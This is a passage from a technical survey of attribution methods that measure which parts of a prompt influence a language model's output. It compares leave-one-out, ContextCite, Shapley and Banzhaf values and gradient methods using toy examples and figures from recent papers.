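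*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) studied long reports that give the same fact more than once, for example in a chart and in a sentence. The researchers covered the place that the benchmark's annotators had marked as the source of the answer, then asked the question again. Across four models, 76% to 94% of the correct answers survived. When the researchers covered every known copy of the fact, only 20% to 53% survived. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering one place would have suggested that the answer did not depend on the fact, while covering every known copy showed that it did. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers chose facts that had copies.

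They also ran ContextCite with 128 ablations on one of the models. When a fact had copies, the marked passage scored about a third of what it did for facts without copies, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally would. This is roughly what one would expect for two or three copies. A user who looks only at the top few passages would miss the fact.

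Yuan and colleagues then automated the choice of which group to cover. A model writes down the fact a passage provides, looks for other places with the same key numbers or phrases, and checks whether each one contains the same fact. Covering everything it found closed 78% of the gap between covering one place and covering all known copies. But no pattern of covering can reveal which copy the model read. The approach also relies on the copies having something recognisable in common, and ten dialect words with different meanings share no number or phrase to search for.

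Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, measured how often leave-one-out finds the evidence that people had marked in a document. They used classifiers built from language models, which choose among fixed answers without writing any text. Their own method, also called Jevidence, predicts leave-one-out scores from the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each token draws on the others. They sorted 3,279 questions into four types:

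- Removing one marked passage lowers the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05.
- No single marked passage does that, but removing all of them together does.
- Removing all the marked passages changes little, but the model keeps its answer if it sees only those passages and changes it if the whole document goes. Unmarked passages must then contain evidence too.
- The rest, which are mostly questions that the model can answer without the document.

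When a single marked passage moves the answer, leave-one-out ranks a marked passage first almost as often as Jevidence does. The gap is 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large, a model trained for such decisions, and 4.6 points on the general model Gemma-4-31B. On the other three types, the gap is 20 to 30 points on Jeff and 34 to 42 on Gemma. ContextCite with 128 ablations beat leave-one-out overall by about 5 to 16 points on all eight models in the main comparison, so removing groups seems to help.

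These figures measure agreement with human-marked evidence, not influence. If a model answers from memory, a score near zero for the marked passage may accurately reflect its influence, yet it counts as a failure here. Cheng and colleagues state that their goal is to find relevant evidence, and Jevidence often finds it even when the model answers wrongly.

A question that needs joint removal also doesn't necessarily involve redundancy. Because probabilities are compressed near 100%, removing one of ten perfectly additive passages can lower the probability by less than 0.05, even though removing all ten lowers it substantially.

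### When the model already knows the answer

A passage that appears only once in the prompt can still be redundant if the model has memorized its content, because deleting the passage doesn't remove that memory.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three models on cybersecurity documents and scored the same contexts before and after training. Scores from ContextCite and two other methods that remove text shifted lower once a model had learned the material. The rankings also changed, and the overlap between those from before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content.

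Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to determine whether a model's answers came from its memory or from the supplied passages. They replaced a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and a model that repeated the original had used its memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers this test could classify came from memory.

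They then used AUROC to measure how well attribution scores predicted whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random answer of each kind in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out reached 0.541 to 0.667, depending on the model. ContextCite with 64 ablations, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.507. Removing the whole context, the largest possible group, gave 0.619 to 0.751. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B are based on only 35 answers from memory.

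Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak results to deletion itself, which removes support for a passage's date without supporting any other date. The model can then fall back on other passages or on memory, whereas a false date forces it to choose between two answers. However, leave-one-out and ContextCite were designed to measure how much a passage contributes, and a passage can contribute to an answer that the model would have given anyway.

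In the first version of the experiment, the researchers changed the dates in the passages but mistakenly left them in the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. This small redundancy roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

Memory is probably a smaller problem for non-literal influence, since a list of animals contains no answer for the model to know already.

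### Should redundant text score zero?

Some researchers think repeated text should score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose RISE, which scores each part of a prompt by the information it adds about the output once all the other parts are known. They worry that repeating an instruction five times could make it look five times as important.

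They illustrate this with someone asking the way to a café. Person A says to turn left after two blocks, and person B repeats the advice. If the visitor turns left, the researchers want A to get the credit and B almost none. But the formula gives both a score of zero, because neither adds anything given the other. The paper proves this for exact duplicates and presents it as an advantage.

In the job application, all ten dialect words therefore score zero. RISE's definition gives it the same blind spot as leave-one-out. In one of the paper's tests, on 30 prompts with the small model GPT-2, the two methods got identical results on both measures. Such scores may be enough for a user who wants to know which parts of a prompt are safe to delete one at a time, but they don't help explain why the answer changed.

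### What stands in for the removed text

So far, we have treated removing a token as only eliminating its influence, but in a real prompt the result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the source and note that they could have used a placeholder instead.

Deleting a sentence is a poor way to test whether its wording affects the answer. If we delete a sentence from the story about the walk in the woods, we also remove an event and make the story shorter. Any of these changes could affect the answer. Replacing the sentence with a paraphrase changes much less.

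In the cough message, which has four errors in ten words, whether leave-one-out works depends on what replaces each word. Deleting "hvae" lowers the error rate from 4/10 to 3/9, so it scores 0.067, while deleting "cough" raises the rate to 4/9, so it scores −0.044. The scores of all ten words add up to zero, although the misspellings shift the output by 0.4. If we correct each word instead of deleting it, each misspelled word scores 0.1 and the others score 0, for a total of 0.4. But someone has to suspect the spelling before they can choose that replacement.

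The animal list has no neutral replacement, and even the sign of an animal's score can depend on which animal replaces it. If "hornet" adds 0.6 to the log-odds, its score is 0.4 when the replacement adds 0.2 and −0.3 when the replacement adds 0.9. Averaging over many replacements makes the score steadier, but the score still depends on which animals are in the pool.

Masking or deleting tokens also produces strange text. This strangeness may itself change the model's output, and that change is then attributed to the missing token. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how strange the altered text is by replacing between 10% and 50% of the tokens in short film reviews and counting how many of the results the model assigned a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews.

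For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b, 93% to 99% of the reviews were that improbable when mask markers replaced the chosen tokens, depending on which attribution method had picked them. When the tokens were deleted instead, the range was 20% to 81%. ContextCite removes random halves of the context, so if it were applied to single words, it would remove as much text as was altered in the most heavily altered of these reviews. The problem also depends on the model, because after Gemma-2b was trained further on the reviews, hardly any altered text counted as unusual, whichever replacement was used.

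The study's remedy is an editor, a second language model that fills the gaps with fluent text. Only 1% to 11% of its rewrites were that improbable for the instruction-tuned model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the editor to compare attribution methods. They rate a method higher when the editor has to rewrite fewer of its top-ranked tokens to flip the model's answer. Tests that delete the top-ranked tokens and measure the drop in the model's output have the same problem with strange text.

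Abbas and colleagues later used false dates as fluent replacements, and their results show that fluency isn't enough. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that seemed to come from memory rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both dates and objected that the source seemed to be wrong.

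Neither kind of replacement is designed for non-literal influence. The false dates change a fact, and the editor learned to rewrite a review so that its label changes, for instance from positive to negative. A test of wording needs a rewrite that keeps the meaning and changes only the style. Boix-Adsera and Tessler came closest to this with the paraphrases they prepared for each sentence of their story. Such paraphrases could replace five sentences at once and keep the plot intact, although a paraphrase can have its own influence on the output, just as a replacement animal does.

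## Do Shapley values share the credit correctly?

Leave-one-out tests each token only in a nearly complete prompt, and random removal tests it mostly in prompts with about half their tokens missing, so both largely miss the influence of the ten dialect words in the job application. Shapley values average a token's effect over prompts of every size, from empty to full, and give each size equal weight.

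Each token keeps its own place in the text, whatever the order in which the tokens are added. As a formula, a token's average effect over all those orders is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i.

For an example small enough to work by hand, recall that harmful documents made Gemini's answers misaligned only when the prompt also asked for a continuation in the same style. Suppose a prompt contains that request (R) and two harmful documents (D1 and D2), and treat each as one token. The shift is complete, v = 1, if the request and at least one document are present, and otherwise v = 0. Three tokens have six orders:

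| Order of adding | Token that raises v from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| R, D1, D2 | D1 |
| R, D2, D1 | D2 |
| D1, R, D2 | R |
| D1, D2, R | R |
| D2, R, D1 | R |
| D2, D1, R | R |

The request scores 4/6 and each document 1/6. Leave-one-out would give the request 1 and each document 0, missing the documents' influence.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties:

- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
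- Symmetry: two tokens get the same score if they make the same difference to every set that contains neither.
- Null player: a token that never changes v scores 0.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each token's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

### A vote among repeated values

Leo Gao argued for Shapley values in 2023, while studying which earlier numbers each number in a model's written-out arithmetic depends on. A model may use the most common value among several places in the text. If three places all contain 23, changing one still leaves a majority of two, so a test that changes one place at a time will find little influence even though the model used all three. Shapley values give each place a third of the credit.

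Shapley values also split the credit equally in the job application, where each dialect word scores 0.1. With m redundant tokens, each scores 1/m, so the individual scores shrink as the cue spreads over more tokens. Their total stays at 1, whereas with random halves the total shrinks too.

Some researchers see this as a defect. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the example of two identical contributors, either of which is enough on its own. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the paper concludes that Shapley values can't detect redundancy. *MinShap* (2026) makes a similar objection to using them for feature selection, since a feature can have a positive score even if it adds nothing once the others are known. Both are good reasons not to use Shapley values to decide what to delete. But for finding out where a shift came from, two values of 1/2 are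 more useful than the two zeros that leave-one-out would give.

### Equal scores for different patterns

Suppose n tokens are interchangeable, so that v(S) depends only on how many tokens S contains. By symmetry, they all have the same score φ. By completeness, n × φ = v(N) − v(∅), and therefore

φ = ( v(N) − v(∅) ) / n

In the additive case and all three threshold cases, the whole shift is 1 and there are ten tokens, so every token scores 0.1. The proof uses only the two ends of v, so the values between them don't affect the scores. In the parity case both ends are 0, so each quotation mark scores 0, the same as a token the model ignores.

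The scores correctly divide the shift equally among the ten tokens, but they don't show how the tokens combine. A score of 0.1 is therefore not always the amount by which v falls when that token is removed. Removing one animal from the list does lower v by 0.1, but removing one dialect word changes nothing, and removing one letter of LIGHTHOUSE eliminates the whole shift.

The individual changes contain more information than their average. Adding an animal changes v by 0.1 in every order. In a threshold case, adding a token changes v by 1 if it is the k-th to arrive and by 0 otherwise, so the change is 1 in a tenth of the orders for any k. The spread of the changes would therefore distinguish the animal list from the three threshold cases. Telling those three apart would also require recording how many tokens were already present when v jumped.

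The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever tokens interact, because the Shapley value splits a group's joint effect equally among its members. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes this rule as characterising the Shapley value. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a model that computes x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where all three inputs are 1 and their averages are 0. Each input scores 1, although setting x₂ to its average lowers the output by 2 and doing the same to x₁ lowers it by only 1. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values can't reveal synergy or redundancy, so detecting these requires separate interaction scores for groups.

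The cough message is different because its words are not interchangeable. Deleting absent words gives each of the four misspelled words a score of about 0.229 and each of the six correct ones about −0.086. These scores add up to the full shift of 0.4, whereas the leave-one-out scores added up to zero. Correcting absent words instead gives the misspelled words 0.1 each and the others 0. Both sets of scores are complete and symmetric, and the choice between them depends entirely on how absent words are replaced.

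### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value is similar to the Shapley value, but it averages a token's effect over all subsets of the other tokens with equal weight. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) applies it to training data. For prompts, it is the score that random halves would give with unlimited samples and no sparsity penalty. Each token gets 0.1 in the additive case, about 0.002 for k = 1 and k = 10, and 0.246 for k = 6.

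The difference comes from how the two methods weight sets of different sizes. The nine other tokens form 512 subsets. Of these, 126 contain five tokens and one is empty. The Shapley value gives each set size a tenth of the total weight. The Banzhaf value gives about a quarter to sets of five and 1/512 to the empty set.

Banzhaf values can therefore distinguish the ornate words from the dialect words, but they still can't distinguish the dialect words from the letters of LIGHTHOUSE, and parity still scores 0. Banzhaf values also lack completeness. The ornate words' scores add up to 2.46 and the dialect words' to 0.02, although the shift is 1 in both cases. But they are less sensitive than Shapley values to small changes in the model's output. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that the Banzhaf value is the most robust of a broad class of averages that includes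 the Shapley value.

### The cost of measuring small scores

Exact Shapley values require v for every subset, so for long prompts researchers sample random orders instead. Suppose 1,000 tokens together add 4 to the log-odds of an answer and share it equally, which makes 0.004 each. Suppose also that, because of interactions, the effect of adding a given token varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1. After M orders, the standard error of its score is

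0.1 / √M

Reducing the standard error to 0.001, a quarter of the score, requires sampling 10,000 token orders. Each order takes about 1,000 runs of the model, one after each token is added, so the total is about 10 million runs. With 100 orders, or about 100,000 runs, the standard error would be 0.01, two and a half times the score, and a ranking of the tokens would mostly reflect noise.

Measuring the total of 4 takes only two runs, one with all the tokens and one with none, so nearly all of the computation goes into dividing the credit among the tokens.

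Several methods get more accurate estimates from the same number of runs. The widely used Kernel SHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted linear formula to the outputs. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) first train a simple model to imitate v on sampled subsets. They compute that model's Shapley values, which takes little compute, and then correct them using an estimate of the model's error. In tests on eight datasets, this method's error was up to 11 times lower than that of ordinary sampling of orders.

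These methods work best when v is easy to approximate. Witter and colleagues note that if v is exactly additive, Kernel SHAP gives exact values once it has enough different subsets to determine one weight per token. For 1,000 tokens, that could take about 1,000 runs instead of 10 million. Unlike a sharp threshold, the animal list is close to additive.

Another shortcut is to train a network once to predict the scores for any input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes one such method, FastSHAP. The paper assigns Shapley values to the words of a question and the parts of an image.

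### When the model's answers are random

All this assumes that v(S) is a fixed number, as it is when one can read the model's log-odds. But many commercial chatbots return only text, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which properties of Shapley values still hold when the output varies in this way.

Shapley values can fail completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), if the software queries the model again each time it needs the same set. In the sum of the scores, every set between the empty and the full one appears with both a plus and a minus sign. These terms cancel when the set has the same value each time, but repeated queries can return different answers. Averaging several answers reduces the discrepancy without removing it.

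Storing and reusing the first answer for each set restores completeness and saves runs. But the scores then describe one random draw, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model's behaviour is less random than it is.

They also prove that symmetry and the null-player property still hold, but only in the sense that a token scores 0 if all its measured effects are 0. When answers are random, a token that does nothing will usually show some measured effects by chance and get a nonzero score. This noise matters little for a symptom that determines a diagnosis, but it could easily hide a token that contributes 0.004.

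Their experiment asked GPT-4.1-mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms and measured how much the answer changed when symptoms were left out. For lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, scores from stored answers stayed close to those from fresh answers, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated more. The fresh-answer scores used as the standard are themselves random, and the researchers present the experiment mainly as an illustration.

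### What complete and linear scores can't settle

The test cases' equal scores are related to a more general theorem. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, for instance whether its output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The user sees the attribution scores and may apply any rule to them.

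Call the rule's sensitivity its lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model whose output does rise, and its specificity its lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model whose output falls. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing without the scores already gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. For example, guessing "rises" 70% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

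The theorem requires that the features be continuous and that the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also include models that behave one way near the input and another way further off, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to both.

When a model has a single feature, completeness alone prevents the feature's score from showing whether the output is rising or falling at the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between them. Another's starts at 0, climbs to 3 at the halfway point, and is back down to 1 and still falling at the input. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for both. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

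The theorem applies to continuous features, so it covers changes in a token's embedding but not directly v(S), where each token is either kept or removed. The test cases show a similar result for the discrete case. When ten tokens each score 0.1, removing one could cause a loss of 0, 0.1 or 1, so no rule based on those scores can determine the loss.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't show that the scores are misleading for any particular network. The scores may still work when the class is restricted. For example, if the model is known to be linear, a positive score for a feature above its baseline means that the output rises as the feature increases. The theorem also doesn't affect the use of the scores for what they measure by definition, such as a token's average effect over all orders.

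*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a 2025 follow-up, finds similar limits for several other kinds of explanation, including plain gradients, when nothing bounds the model's complexity. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that Shapley values become informative if the provider also reports how stable they are for similar inputs. Even stable scores can mislead if features interact. In one model that predicts heart disease, the scores for age rose with age among similar patients, but raising one patient's age lowered the predicted risk, because the scores of other features can change with age too.

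In an additive model, however, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature and tracks its effect exactly. Shapley values should therefore work well for the animal lists, where individual animals accounted for about 87% of the variance.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise choosing a concrete question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it, which can work better than complicated attribution methods. For the job application, a useful question might be how many dialect words must be replaced before the recommendation changes. Replacing one word with standard English, then two, and so on would answer this without computing any scores.

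### An audit of wording and formatting

Direct queries can also accompany Shapley values. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, reports each score next to the effect of adding the piece alone to an otherwise blank prompt and the effect of removing it from the complete one. For the test cases, these numbers are:

| Pattern over ten tokens | Added alone | Shapley value | Removed alone |
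|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold, k = 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Threshold, k = 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Together they separate all five patterns, although any threshold from 2 to 9 would give the same row as k = 6.

Mohammadi studies language models as stand-ins for customers in market research. In his main example, he asks a model to choose between flight A ($200, five hours) and flight B ($350, two hours) by answering with a single letter. He measures the log-odds of A against B. In the latest version of the paper, he tests Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

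One analysis divides the credit among a $150 change in the price of A and ten small edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. Every combination of these changes is a complete, readable question, unlike the strange text that deletion produces. The 2,048 combinations are few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the 16 versions of the flight question, counting effects in either direction. For the Gemma models, the price change received more credit on three quarters of the versions.

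As with parity, a Shapley value near zero can conceal effects in both directions. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds for A by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was added after all the others. In a game with only the ten edits, its Shapley value was −0.08. Mohammadi also changed "costs $200" to "costs only $200" in all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits. Adding "only" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 combinations and less likely in 429, and its Shapley value was 0.03.

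A second analysis divides the credit among the 49 words, values and line breaks of the flight question, replacing most of the missing pieces with an underscore. It samples 1,000 orderings of the pieces, which requires about 50,000 prompts. The standard errors reported for Muse Glimmer's main scores are between 0.02 and 0.05, so this analysis could not have detected a token that contributes 0.004.

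The two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of Muse Glimmer's credit, and the largest single score went to the letter B in the instruction "Answer with a single letter, A or B". Yet the prices and times did affect the model's choice. Removing any one of them from the complete question moved the log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3, several times its Shapley value. And when one flight was cheaper and no slower, or faster and no more expensive, all four models chose it with probability above 90%.

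The scores are low because most of the averaged prompts lack many words, and a price surrounded by underscores means little. The percentage also depends on how one divides the prompt. On Qwen, the median share of the prices and times was 19.1% with 49 pieces, 40.8% when Mohammadi grouped the words into ten phrases, and 64.7% when he treated everything except the four values as one piece.

Averaging over incomplete prompts can also make a non-literal influence look smaller than it is. When the prompt didn't describe the customer, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 91.5%. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered this to 56.2%, a shift of about 2.1 in log-odds, but the sentence received only about 1% of the Shapley credit.

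## Do gradient methods register it?

Estimating Shapley values for a long prompt can take millions of runs of the model. Plain gradient methods take one forward run and one backward run, because the backward run traces how the output depends on all the embeddings at once. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports one example that took 0.069 seconds for the forward run and 0.027 seconds for the backward run. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it may not predict the effect of removing a token, which is a larger change.

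### From slopes to scores

Let eᵢ be the embedding of token i and f the output score. The gradient ∂f/∂eᵢ is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the embedding, and a method has to reduce that list to a single score. The simplest score is its length:

gradient score = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖

A length is never negative, so this score doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers the output. Gradient × input does have a sign. It multiplies each rate of change by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

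gradient × input = eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

This estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and f kept changing at its present rate all the way down. Integrated Gradients doesn't assume a constant rate. It averages the gradient along the line from the baseline e′ to the real embeddings e:

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, software evaluates the gradient at a few dozen points along the path, so the method needs a few dozen times as much compute as a single gradient.

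Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit's share of the score is called its relevance, and the unit passes it to the units that fed into it in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit's value of 4 is the sum of contributions of 3 and 1, and its relevance is 0.8, its two inputs get 0.6 and 0.2. Attention and other steps that are not plain sums need their own rules, and different rules give different versions of LRP. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called AttnLRP, which amounts to gradient × input with altered rules for the backward pass. AttnLRP doesn't strictly preserve the total relevance from layer to layer.

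### A vote that is already decided

The test cases only say what happens when a token stays or goes, so they have no gradients. A smooth function can stand in for the ornate story. Let xᵢ be 1 if token i is fully present and 0 if it is absent, with every value in between allowed, and let

f = σ(2(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 5)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The ten tokens vote on the output. With four of them present, f is 0.12. It is 0.50 with five, 0.88 with six and 0.99995 with all ten. The gradient for each token is 2f(1 − f), which gives these scores for the full prompt:

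| Method | Score per token | Sum of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00009 | 0.0009 |
| Gradient × input | 0.00009 | 0.0009 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Together the tokens raise f from almost 0 to almost 1, but only the values in the last row add up to that change. The other rows are so low because f is saturated. With ten votes for the output, it has levelled off just below 1, and slightly reducing one token barely changes it. Gradients can also give totals that are too high. With five tokens present, each has a gradient of 0.5, so gradient × input assigns them a total of 2.5, although f has risen by only 0.5.

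If f is the probability of an answer, attributing its log-odds instead avoids the saturation. The log-odds are 2(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 5), which is linear, so every method in the table gives each token a score of 2. But saturation can also occur inside the model. If the log-odds depend on an internal unit that responds to ornate words and levels off after the sixth, the gradient of the log-odds is also close to zero.

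The result of LRP depends on its rules. Suppose that relevance passes unchanged through σ. If the next rule divides it among the ten tokens only, each gets 0.1. But the sum inside σ also contains a constant of −10, which offsets half of the tokens' combined contribution of 20. If the rule also gives the constant a proportional share, the constant gets −1 and each token gets 0.2.

### The path between baseline and prompt

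Integrated Gradients avoids the saturation problem because its path crosses the region where the output is still sensitive to each token. Halfway along the path, each token's gradient is 0.5, more than 5,000 times its value at the end.

Like Shapley values, Integrated Gradients divides the whole change equally among interchangeable tokens, so it would also give the animals 0.1 each.

A vocabulary has a fixed set of embeddings, and a point halfway between the embedding of "hvae" and a vector of zeros will almost never be one of them. Training included no such inputs, so the model's behaviour on them may have little to do with how it processes text. Yet in the vote, about 76% of the credit comes from the middle fifth of the path, the part furthest from real text at either end.

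The baseline also matters. If the ten tokens start at 0.8 instead of 0, f rises only from 0.9975 to 0.99995 along the path, and each token correctly gets an equal share of that small change, 0.00024. Concluding from these scores that the tokens have no influence would be like comparing the ornate story with a slightly less ornate one and concluding that style has no effect.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). At the input (0, 0) the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients from the baseline (−1, −1) also gives zero, because f is flat along the whole path. Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would change the output. The example shows that a score of zero doesn't rule out influence at other inputs, but f is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there was no change in output for Integrated Gradients to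 attribute.

### What curvature adds

HETA's answer to flat gradients is to measure curvature too, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes. The table of these second derivatives is the Hessian. HETA combines three quantities into one score for each token:

score(i) = Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Iᵢ)

Sᵢ measures curvature around the token. Iᵢ measures how much masking token i alone changes the next-token probabilities. Mᵢ is a weight based on how strongly attention carries information from token i to the answer position, and β and γ set the balance between Sᵢ and Iᵢ.

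Curvature does improve the estimate in the vote, though not by much. At the full prompt, the second derivative of f with respect to the sum of the x's is −0.00018. Using slope and curvature together, the estimated drop in f from removing m tokens is

0.00009 × (m + m²)

For one token, adding the second-order term to the gradient estimate gives a drop of 0.00018, closer to the true 0.0003 than the gradient's 0.00009. For all ten tokens, it raises the estimate from 0.0009 to 0.01, but the true drop is 1. Curvature is also tiny near a saturated point, and in the example with max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) it is exactly zero at the input.

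Pramanik and colleagues prove that the error of a gradient-only estimate equals half of a curvature term. In their proof, the curvature is at some point between the masked prompt and the full one, but HETA measures it at the full prompt. In the vote, the curvature needed to account for the error is about 0.02, more than 100 times the curvature at the full prompt.

HETA's computed Sᵢ also uses only the part of the Hessian for a single token's embedding. That part shows how a token's effect changes as its own embedding changes, not as other tokens change. For f = x₁x₂, where each token matters only if the other is present, each token's own second derivative is 0, and the mixed derivative, which the computation omits, is 1. Iᵢ doesn't make up for this omission, since it masks one token at a time and would give zero to each of the ten dialect words in the job application.

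There is still good evidence that first-order scores miss influence in real models. On 2,000 examples, Pramanik and colleagues replaced tokens' contributions inside the model with those from a reference run and measured the drop in the probability of the correct next token. For GPT-J 6B, the rank correlation between these drops and plain gradient scores was 0.41, compared with 0.78 for HETA. Among the gradient's top ten tokens, 35% had almost no effect, compared with 12% for HETA. The results for Llama-3.1 70B were similar.

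Only some of this advantage comes from curvature. Without the attention weight, HETA's correlation on GPT-J fell to 0.53. In a separate, more direct test of curvature, replacing it with squared gradients lowered a deletion-based score from 0.61 to 0.52 and nearly halved the running time. Across four models, HETA placed a token from the known evidence among its top five in 86% of cases, and in 77% without curvature. Removing either of the other two components reduced performance more. So curvature seems to help, but these experiments mostly concern stories and facts in which particular words support the next word.

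### Attributing the whole distribution

The scores so far each explain one number, such as the log-odds between two answers, but an open-ended prompt may have no obvious pair of answers to compare. *Jacobian Scopes* therefore includes two methods that need no target token.

Fisher Scope starts from the model's final internal state, from which it computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Changing this state in some directions shifts the probabilities a lot, and in others hardly at all. The method finds the direction u₁ that shifts them most. It then scores token t by how strongly a small change in its embedding can move the state in that direction:

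score(t) = ‖u₁ᵀ Jₜ‖

The Jacobian Jₜ contains the rates at which the final state changes with the token's embedding. Temperature Scope works the same way but uses the direction that changes the model's confidence. Each needs only one backward pass.

If only two answers were possible, u₁ would be the direction that changes their log-odds. Fisher Scope would then give all ten votes the same substantial score, even when the probability is 0.99995. Fisher Scope wouldn't help with saturation deeper inside the model, where the tokens hardly move the final state. Its scores are also never negative, so it can't separate the animals that push towards 5 from those that push towards 7.

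Liu and colleagues tested their methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the last word of a passage in one task and translate German into English in the other. Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the 5%, 10% or 20% highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct token over 1,000 passages. The better of the two methods beat the best established gradient method significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

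The improvements were often small. When Llama-3.2 1B predicted last words, the average drop was 1.32 for both new methods, 1.28 for gradient × input, 1.19 for Integrated Gradients and 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average drop was 1.86 for Temperature Scope and 1.72 for gradient × input.

Integrated Gradients did surprisingly badly, given its large lead in the vote. It was clearly better than gradient × input in only one of the 12 combinations and clearly worse in six. This may be because its path runs through embeddings that match no text, or because the passages rarely saturate the model, but Liu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

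The test also gives little information about evenly distributed influence. If 200 tokens contribute equally, removing any 20 takes away a tenth of the total influence, so a perfect ranking scores no better than a random one.

### Do heatmaps explain real failures?

Tan and colleagues used LRP to explain mistakes that Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters made on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they found the first wrong token in the answer and an alternative that would have corrected the answer. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the preceding tokens. In one example, the prompt was to write a travel itinerary without commas. The model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked, and the heatmap shows that the word "commas" in the instruction contributed almost nothing against the comma.

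When the heatmap did not help explain a failure, they built an attribution graph, which traces how relevance moves between tokens and layers. Two annotators judged whether each failure could now be explained.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Suitable for analysis | Explained by heatmap or graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents) | 300 | 17.0% | most, by heatmap alone |
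| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 19.6% | 12 of 19 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from how many failures the annotators sorted by cause in a first round of annotation, since they sorted only failures that one of the two tools had explained. By the same inference, 3 failures on IFEval, 11 on MATH and 7 on EvalPlus stayed unexplained.

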